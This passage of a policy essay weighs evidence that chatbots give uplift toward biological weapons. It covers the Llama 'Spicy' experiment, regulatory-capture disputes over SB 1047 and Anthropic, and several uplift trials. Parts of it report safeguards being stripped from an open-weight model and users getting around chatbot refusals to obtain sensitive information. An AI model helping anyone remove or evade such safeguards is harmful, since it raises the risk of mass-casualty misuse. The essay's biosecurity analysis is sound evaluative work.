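Nobody obtained a complete plan, though one person came very close. The team had compiled a private checklist of the key information and scored the conversations against it. When a participant missed an item, the researchers asked Spicy about it themselves, and each time the model could supply the answer. They estimated that it could guide a user along the easiest route in thirty minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. An amateur has no easy way to do that, and the participants wasted considerable time on facts and citations that the models had made up.

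Gopal and colleagues compared only Base and Spicy. The comparison supports their claim that safeguards on an open-weight model are cheap to remove. They put the cost at $200, against several million dollars to train such a model from scratch. But the comparison cannot measure uplift, because every participant had a chatbot. The team had built its checklist from online resources and scientific publications, so an expert could already have assembled the information from public sources. As 1a3orn pointed out, the study did not show how much of it a non-expert would have found with Google.

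The researchers withheld the detailed chat logs and the contents of the checklist as information hazards, and offered an expanded set of logs, case by case, to readers with legitimate interests. This was a sensible form of summary disclosure, but concern about information hazards does not explain the missing control group. The team could have given the same task to people with only a search engine, scored them against the same checklist, and published the scores with the key items hidden, as it did for the chatbot users, because a score such as "four items out of ten" is no use to a terrorist.

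### The disputed revision

1a3orn and others criticised the first version of the paper for the missing comparison and for the virology training. They argued that the team had trained a model on openly available papers and then blamed the model for information that the papers contained. On 1 November the researchers posted a second version. According to 1a3orn, it stated that Spicy had learned nothing appreciable from the virology papers and behaved much like a model that had only lost its safeguards. The paper contained no experiment comparing the two models, and 1a3orn objected that the researchers had edited the text to avoid a criticism without explaining how they knew the new statement was true.

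The new statement may well be correct. The virology training cost about $20, which does not buy much, and the team may have had informal grounds for the statement, since it thanked volunteers who had tested its earlier models. But readers could not check this, and 1a3orn was right to object, because the researchers had answered a complaint about weak evidence with another claim and had not shown the evidence for it.

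1a3orn also concluded that if training on virology papers adds so little, a developer could leave virology out of a model from the start and safely release the weights. This goes too far, since one cheap attempt in 2023 is weak evidence of what a determined group could do with more money. But the idea has some merit, and Soice and colleagues had themselves recommended removing the most dangerous publications from training data.

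### Existing models or future ones

Commenters fairly complained about how the essay described the paper by Seger and colleagues, who had not called for a ban on existing models. In a footnote, they said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky, and they made no prediction about the next generation. They wanted developers to assess a model's risks and hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models.

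But 1a3orn pointed to an earlier passage in the same paper, where Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. They also made specific recommendations to governments. The passage is not quite a prediction, but a legislator could understandably read it as one. One of the paper's coauthors accepted as valid some criticism of the quality of the biological literature it cited and of how strongly it had made its case.

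The essay also had a sampling problem. 1a3orn treated this one paper as representative of the evidence because four AI policy specialists had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that all four were its coauthors. The essay is a good audit of one paper's footnotes but a less reliable assessment of the whole field.

Another correction concerned the word "criminalize", which 1a3orn had used freely. Gopal and colleagues had proposed that developers who release a model's weights should be liable for catastrophes the model contributes to and have to buy insurance. 1a3orn replied that this would amount to a ban, and that a similar rule in 1995 would have eliminated most open-source software. The outline of the scheme also included "severe criminal penalties" for going without insurance, which weakened the correction.

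A co-author of the Llama experiment, who was not speaking for the whole team, gave the fullest reply. The co-author wrote that a search-engine control "would have substantially increased the methodological rigor" of the paper. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons", which the co-author did not list. 1a3orn had suggested that the missing control groups might be an unfortunate oversight or might reflect what a funder wanted, but a deliberate choice for unstated reasons does not clearly match either explanation. The co-author also agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

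The author conceded nothing about future models, arguing that chatbots matter less as stores of information than as cheap expert tutors that can explain a design or interpret a result. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research or general biology within three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different. This is a good argument. 1a3orn answered that specialised biological models would probably matter more, and that chatbots would speed up laboratory work only in the generic way that a spreadsheet does. Neither had data, and the missing control group is not evidence that the forecast was wrong.

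Still, the argument about tutors does not depend on the experiment. 1a3orn imagined a world in which internet search arrived only in 2020, and rewrote the team's defence of its paper with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The result read just as well, yet few people would accept it as a case for outlawing search engines. The defence's author granted that the team could perhaps have made its case without the experiment, but thought the point would have been less clear to policy audiences. This concession was 1a3orn's biggest success in the dispute. Researchers may honestly demonstrate something they already believe, but a legislator who mistakes the demonstration for a test will give it far too much weight.

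On the blocker test, a commenter asked for evidence that attackers were held back by the lack of a tutor rather than by the difficulty of manufacture. The author replied that expert advice was useful during experiments and that equipment was easier to obtain than people assumed, but declined to give details on a public forum because of information hazards. Someone with a degree in molecular biology disagreed, saying the barriers were mostly practical. The discussion could not get much further because a full answer would explain which step is hardest and how an attacker might get past it. The substitution test, by contrast, can be answered in public without much danger by comparing a model with a search engine. 1a3orn was entitled to ask for the evidence, and the author was also right not to post it.

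### "Absolutely above reproach"

Another commenter, who disclosed working at SecureBio, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, and wanted to see the Llama experiment repeated with a group that had no chatbot. But the commenter thought 1a3orn had overlooked that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they consider dangerous to share. In the commenter's view, these people were convinced by a mixture of evidence they can share and evidence they can't, so outsiders who see only the published part will find their confidence puzzling. The commenter immediately conceded that someone who has misread a secret example "is still wrong".

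This is a plausible account of how the researchers came to their views. It gives an outsider some reason not to assume bad faith when a published argument looks poorly supported, but much less reason to believe the conclusion, because a mistaken researcher with a secret example would be just as confident as a correct one.

1a3orn agreed with most of this but drew a stricter conclusion. An organisation that wants laws passed on the strength of secret information is making an extraordinary request in a democracy, and must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and freedom from bias. 1a3orn named several conditions:

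- The reasoning that the organisation does publish should be extremely easy to follow.
- It should offer ways for others to prove it wrong.
- It should not claim more than the evidence supports.
- The organisation should invite trusted people who disagree with it into adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work on a study together, and should pay them for their time.
- Researchers should not leap from an experiment to a policy proposal in the same paper. They should first set out their whole model of biological risk, explain what language models add to it, and describe what would count as evidence that the models add nothing.

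The employee doubted that secret evidence was extraordinary in security matters, since laws on spying and nuclear secrets often draw on what intelligence agencies know. That is true, but it makes a better case for officials with the power to demand evidence than for a non-profit that decides who may see its chat logs. Another commenter brought up Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

More usefully, the employee separated the secret part of the argument from the rest. The case for liability went roughly as follows. Language models without safeguards will soon pass both of 1a3orn's tests, if they don't already. Safeguards may keep finished models from helping attackers, but anyone can strip them from a model with public weights. Liability would push developers to invest in safeguards that are harder to remove and to estimate the danger before releasing a model. As far as the employee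 knew, only the claim about the two tests depended on information that would be hazardous to publish, so anyone can examine the rest. An outside checker therefore has much less to examine, though the remaining claim is the one 1a3orn had disputed all along.

Taken literally, no organisation could be "absolutely above reproach", and 1a3orn did not say who would judge. The separate conditions are much more reasonable, and none of them requires anyone to publish a recipe. Paid adversarial collaboration seems the most promising. A sceptic who had agreed to keep the hazardous details confidential could have read the Llama chat logs, helped to design the search-engine comparison, and said publicly whether the results were convincing. Payment matters because checking is slow. 1a3orn had examined only the biology citations and was not willing to check the rest unpaid. The SecureBio employee called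 the general direction "very valuable" and hoped that biosecurity organisations would pursue it.

Gopal and colleagues had already met some of the conditions by describing their design, naming their funder and offering logs to some readers. But they put an experiment and a proposed law in the same paper, and did not say what result would have persuaded them that releasing the weights was safe. They could have stated that in advance without revealing anything about the virus.

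## The charge that undisclosed evidence serves lobbying

When 1a3orn's essay listed clean funding among its conditions, journalists were already asking who paid for the warnings about AI. Critics suspected *regulatory capture*, in which an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Withholding evidence adds to the suspicion, because a company with a weak result can sound as alarmed as one with a strong result if nobody can check. It also favours people who can brief officials privately, because their critics never hear the briefings. The resulting rules may then burden smaller competitors or open-weight developers most.

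That last step depends on which companies a rule covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law costs each covered developer $10 million a year. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, and 20% for one with $50 million. If the law exempts the smaller company, only the larger one pays, and the advantage shifts to the smaller one.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

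In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid the fellows through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing at which Amodei testified, had one who had come directly from OpenAI.

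The foundation's funding included work on biological risk. In April and May 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity, and Matheny had discretion over how to spend both. Amodei cited Matheny to the Senate in July, and in September Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic in 2021. A senator who heard similar warnings from Anthropic, RAND and a fellow in the senator's office might have counted three independent sources, although one donor had put money into all of them.

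The most awkward document was an email of 19 April from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. He attached a plan to make companies get a government licence for advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

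Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked what the claims of catastrophe were based on. A specialist in congressional oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

The accused responded to most of these criticisms. RAND said that Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, that funders could not influence its findings, and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon said it neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks nor sent them to particular offices. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes,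 though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies but not start-ups.

Politico documented the funding well, but it did not show that a grant had changed a research finding. RAND's early trial with Gryphon had found no significant difference in the science, which would be unexpected if the researcher had been paid to produce alarm. Politico also did not report that any fellow or grantee had relied on secret test results. Alstott wanted to keep a policy proposal private. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website.

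A follow-up, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers said the funded staffers were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. One critic called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". That comparison left out technology companies' spending on lobbying, which became very visible in California the following year.

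### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. KQED reported that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. The harms it named included mass-casualty biological weapons. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

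Anthropic cited undisclosed evidence in support. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August 2024 that its work with biodefence and other experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years", but it gave no results. In the same letter, it complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify the outcome of companies' safety tests. Yet a month earlier Anthropic had asked the legislature to lower its expectations of "independently reproducible testing procedures" because methods were still changing quickly. That is a fair point about a young science, but it is hard to reconcile with asking the governor to accept findings that Anthropic had not disclosed.

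Anthropic's conduct was otherwise unusual for a company trying to burden its rivals with rules. In its July letter, it declined to support the bill as written and asked legislators to drop a planned state agency, to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, and to let officials raise the size threshold so that the law covered fewer models. In August, after many of its amendments had been adopted, Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs but that it was not certain. A company that expects to be regulated has an obvious interest in milder regulation, but it is harder to see how these requests would have hurt small competitors.

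The large companies that stood to gain from entrenchment mostly opposed the bill, which counts against the claim that strict safety law benefits big AI companies. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Michigan Public (2024) also lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the opponents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer wrote that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

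The best criticism of the evidence came from two Democratic members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024). They saw "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law and preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, which is close to 1a3orn's Blocker Principle. They also worried that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their power. This directly answers Levine, because exempting small companies saves them money but may leave the regulator dealing only with the largest ones.

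Eight business and policy groups made a weaker case in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They called the weapons harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but only an attack could meet that standard of proof. They described the damage to California's economy as "all too real", although this was also a forecast because the bill had not become law.

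Supporters relied on authority. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that "as some of the experts who understand these systems most" they could confidently call the risks probable, but they offered no data. They did make the good point that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. This argument works well for liability, which costs little if no catastrophe happens, but less well for audits and paperwork, which cost money either way.

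Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he did not want to wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for advice on new guardrails. Li had vocally opposed the bill, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

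### David Sacks against Anthropic

The accusation reached the White House in May 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said on a podcast that Anthropic sensationalized legitimate concerns. His examples included its warnings about biological weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly supports him. He said the concerns were "being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Anthropic had withheld much of its evidence, so Sacks could fairly say that the public had not seen enough, but the public could not inspect the withheld material to check his claim that no evidence existed.

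On 14 October he went further, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The exchange barely touched on biology, if at all. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Amodei published a rebuttal. The company has generally answered the capture charge by pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers in laws it has supported.

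In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for several dangers, including biological weapons, Axios reported. Two days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm* (2026). Sacks, who had left his AI post in March, defended the government's position the next day, citing conversations with people inside and outside government. This time Anthropic itself could not examine the reasons for a restriction. Officials lifted the order within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

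The dispute became much more concrete in October 2026, when a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. Sacks attacked its definition of a frontier model, which he said was any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the individual calculations that make up training). He put current frontier models at about 10²⁷, so the line would sit at

10²⁵ / 10²⁷ = 1%

of the computing power at the actual frontier. California and New York had since passed laws that used 10²⁶. In a later post, which OhmyNews quotes, he added that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" inherit all the obligations.

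If Sacks described the draft correctly, it is his best evidence. In 2024, Anthropic had accepted a compute threshold of 10²⁶ and wanted officials to be able to raise it. It had also asked for a high spending threshold before an adapted model counted as a new one, so that the rule would fall on larger companies. Two years later, its own draft set the compute threshold ten times lower, even though the largest models had grown. There are innocent explanations. Sacks noted that the European Union already used 10²⁵, so the drafters may have copied it, and Newsom had warned that small models could be dangerous. But the draft is hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote on 30 November. He said the regulation Anthropic supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", in a passage that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces. Sacks replied that the regulatory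 capture "could not be more obvious".

Other critics thought Anthropic was asking for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), objected that the draft would override state safety laws without a very strong federal standard in return. He quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, as saying that the draft could be improved, that the company would revise the language on state laws, and that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left state regulation unconstrained. If Sacks and Mowshowitz are both right, the draft would have burdened small firms while freeing a large one from state rules. That is roughly what regulatory capture looks like, but a clumsy opening offer could look the same.

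### What their positions cost them

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, took a financial loss for his position. In July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose tools seemed well suited to supplying the audit data that SB 1047 would require. Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) denied that it was or would become an auditing company, and announced that Hendrycks was giving up his entire stake to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million, though valuing such a young company is partly guesswork. Hendrycks acted only after the accusation, but he could have stopped supporting the bill and kept the shares. His choice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not evidence about whether chatbots help people make weapons.

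Anthropic's sacrifices are harder to assess. Its advocacy made it a powerful enemy in the White House. In his November essay, Amodei said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. One critic quoted by Hot Air suggested that Anthropic had merely missed its schedule and that it "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint", and outsiders cannot tell which account is true.

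Some of Anthropic's proposals match its commercial interest. The verified-user access it proposed in September 2026 suits a company that hosts its model, but open-weight developers can't offer it. SB 1047 would have required other companies to adopt the kind of safety plan Anthropic already had. But this match doesn't show whether the motive is greed or conviction, because a company that sincerely thought open weights dangerous would also keep its own models closed, and would then profit from restrictions on everyone else's.

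Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Venture capitalists such as Sacks make money when start-ups grow, and rules can slow that growth. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that some venture firms spread rumours that SB 1047 would send founders to jail. The rumour had some basis, since Anthropic's July letter had asked legislators to remove mentions of criminal penalties and perjury. Anyone who dismisses the warnings because Moskovitz's money supports some of them should be equally suspicious of the reassurances.

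Industry money does not explain all the doubts, either. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) called the risk from chatbots hypothetical and argued that acquiring the skill to handle pathogens is a greater barrier than acquiring the pathogens. The US State Department sponsored their work, under an administration that had treated the danger as serious in an executive order. Funding is a good reason to check claims on both sides, but it does not make them false.

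### Bad faith, motivated reasoning and exploited concern

A charge of "regulatory capture" can mean that a company is lying, that it is fooling itself, or that someone else is exploiting an honest warning. People who make the charge often switch between these meanings, although each requires different evidence.

To show bad faith, an accuser would need something like an internal message in which executives admit that they do not believe the warning, or a test result that contradicts it. Sacks's phrase "fear-mongering" implies bad faith, but he produced no such evidence. He also produced none for his suggestion, reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an alarmed Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated". *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) adds that a communications firm had sought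 interviews for Coxon, but people with sincere warnings also hire publicists. Anthropic also told legislators in its July 2024 letter that systems at the time were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm, which it would have had little reason to volunteer if it were trying to frighten them.

Motivated reasoning is more plausible and much harder to rule out. People who sincerely believe a conclusion may check it less carefully when their employer, funder or friends would welcome it. Secrecy then keeps hostile readers from finding their mistakes. Raji came close to describing this bias when she called the Open Philanthropy network "so homogenous in their ideology". An investor who is certain that his companies need no regulation can make the same error.

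A company could also give an honest warning and still use it to obtain a convenient law. Lofgren and Eshoo's worry about large firms and their regulator did not depend on anyone being insincere. The worry also appears on the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. An outsider can check for this kind of exploitation without seeing the withheld evidence, because it has to appear in the text of the law. Congress could raise the threshold in Anthropic's draft from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, or exempt start-ups that adapt someone else's model, without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

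## Published uplift experiments and the results held back

Who profits from a warning would matter less if outsiders could look up how much AI systems help people do dangerous biology. They have partly been able to since January 2024, when RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled trial. A larger trial in a wet lab followed in 2026. All three had fairly reassuring main results, and the researchers disclosed far more than Anthropic had in 2023. But the public sees only the trials that someone chose to publish, and those may not be typical.

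### Two trials from January 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, described RAND's trial. Fifteen teams of three played the attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (*b*) and operational feasibility (*o*). RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

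viability = √(*b* × *o*).

A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, which makes sense because an attack needs both.

The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the viability of the teams' plans. According to the news site DailyAI, the chatbot teams' plans were marginally less viable than the others, and no team produced a workable one. Some of the chatbots' answers were worrying, but they generally mirrored what was readily available online. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 were not capable enough to help plan a biological attack, though they had not measured how far short the chatbots fell.

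The trial had only four internet-only teams, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers thought differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had studied only planning but had announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists Gryphon as a participant in this trial, so it may be the early trial Casagrande had mentioned a month before, in which chatbots helped with operations but not with the science. If so, the combined score could have hidden the improvement. Suppose chatbots raised the operational score from 4 to 6 while biology stayed at 3. Viability would rise only from about 3.5 to 4.2, which would be hard to detect in a trial this small. The operational improvement could also have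 disappeared in a later analysis.

RAND had good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker. Its decision to leave out the names of the two chatbots is harder to defend, because RAND found that they did not help. Without the names, a reader can't tell whether RAND had tested the best models of the time.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 100 people who worked alone. Fifty had biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and releasing a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

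GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI compared many outcomes and required stronger evidence for each. It did this to limit false positives, which occur in about one in twenty tests at the usual 5% level when there is no real effect. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It interpreted the results as a sign that the model may help experts find information about biological threats, whereas RAND had taken its own non-significant result as reassurance.

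The experts' larger gain does not prove that chatbots help experts more, because OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI withheld the full task list and the grading rubric as information hazards, but it published detailed results and a sample task with some grading criteria. This was a reasonable amount to disclose. OpenAI also limited the number of participants because every repetition of the trial would teach more people about biological threats, so the trial could detect only very large effects. The company admitted that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

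Gryphon wrote the tasks and rubric for this trial too, and Casagrande co-wrote the study. The two trials were therefore not fully independent of each other or of Gryphon, which had tested Claude for Anthropic. Gryphon deserves credit for helping to produce two results that did little to support its own warnings.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

RAND and OpenAI had tested only what people could write down. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the full results of Active Site's wet-lab trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials used in place of dangerous ones. The participants were trained in safety and in using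 chatbots but not in laboratory technique, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The chatbot group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, or 5.2%. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, or 6.6%. The measured uplift was therefore

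5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

Nine successes are far too few for a firm conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a doubling of the odds of success would have had only a 36% chance of reaching statistical significance.

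Other measurements favoured the chatbots more. Chatbot users did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling, though the probability of at least some benefit was about 86% under their model. They added the pooled analysis because so few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

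The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when the task was to assemble DNA. Over the eight weeks, the people who had chatbots came to find them less helpful, while the people without them grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

The researchers had less reason for secrecy than RAND or OpenAI, because the work was harmless. They released their analysis plan and code, but their availability statement does not mention the participants' conversations with the chatbots. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and "authorized publication". Two funders each had a representative on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies. There is no sign that the board interfered with the results, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have authorised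 publication if 40% of the chatbot users had produced a virus.

### An alarming result that appeared in public

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much more worrying results from a trial run mainly by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. "In silico" means on a computer. Fifty-seven novices answered hard biology questions or completed coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Chatbots raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Experts had taken four of the tests with only the internet, and novices with chatbots outscored them on three.

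Zhang and colleagues wrote that chatbots made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. For an accuracy of *p*, the odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), so an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. According to the abstract, 89.6% of chatbot users "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the body of the paper, the 89.6% are people who gave no indication of difficulty, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

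Chatbots working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, and the novices' answers often seem to have contained chatbot-written text. The trial therefore partly measured how well novices could pass on a chatbot's answer, a skill that may be enough for a written question but not for laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

Both trials used chatbots from mid-2025, including versions of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The results probably differ so much because the tasks were different. Legislators could form opposite impressions depending on which trial a speaker cited, even if the speaker described it truthfully and in full.

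Zhang and colleagues published their aggregate results but left out operational detail, showing that researchers can report an alarming measurement without publishing instructions. They argued that concealing the evidence "would obscure a rapidly changing risk landscape" and hinder governance.

Even an effect too small for the wet-lab trial to detect might matter. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers with their plans. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, though his 90% range for the higher figure ran from 0.15% to 13%. Righetti was also a senior author of the wet-lab trial. At the upper end of that trial's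 confidence interval, success would rise from 6.6% to

2.62 × 6.6% ≈ 17%,

a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. So the trial could not quite exclude an effect of the size that worried him, although its separate and simplified tasks were easier than making influenza from start to finish.

### How publication can distort the record

An attacker learns very little from a finding of no difference, so researchers can publish it safely. If they found that a particular chatbot tripled people's success at a particular step, they might hold the result back, because an attacker could learn from it which tool to use and where it helps. When enough researchers make that choice, the public record looks reassuring even if the danger is real. People with private evidence often have this selection effect in mind when they say that outsiders would worry more if they knew more.

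Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose researchers run ten studies, of which eight come out alarming if the risk is serious and two if it is not. Suppose also that they publish a quarter of the alarming studies and nine tenths of the reassuring ones.

| | Alarming and published | Reassuring and published | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is serious | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 6.2 |
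| Risk is not serious | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 2.3 |

Suppose the risk is serious and eight of ten studies produce alarming results. If about six of those eight are held back, the public sees about two studies on each side and may conclude that the evidence is evenly split.

The unpublished studies carry information too. Suppose an outsider knows that somebody ran a study and never published it. That had a probability of 0.62 if the risk is serious and 0.23 if it is not, and the ratio is

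0.62 / 0.23 ≈ 2.7.

Someone who began 30% confident that the risk was serious should now be about 54% confident.

Under these assumptions, a published study is reassuring about 94% of the time if the risk is not serious and 47% of the time if it is. Each reassuring study therefore still favours the view that the risk is not serious by about two to one.

The filter could also work the other way. A company or campaign group might announce its alarming findings, perhaps without the data, and never write up the reassuring ones. Suppose researchers publish nine tenths of the alarming studies and only a quarter of the reassuring ones. The published record would then look evenly split when the risk is not serious, and a study would be 2.7 times as likely to be missing as when the risk is serious. An outsider who thinks the two filters equally likely should infer nothing about the risk from a missing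 study, because the probability that a study is missing, averaged over the two filters, is about 0.43 whether the risk is serious or not.

Studies also go unpublished for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a lack of money or a researcher changing jobs. If this happens to half of all studies, and the first filter applies to the rest, the ratio drops from 2.7 to about 1.3. A missing study is therefore good evidence only for someone who knows roughly why studies go unpublished.

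### Looking for each filter in practice

Suppression of alarming trials is plausible but poorly documented. Neither *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* nor Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies in June 2025, identified a case in which researchers completed an alarming uplift trial and then withheld it. This is only mildly reassuring, since reviewers would not find a well-hidden trial. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is a clear counterexample, at least for tests on a computer.

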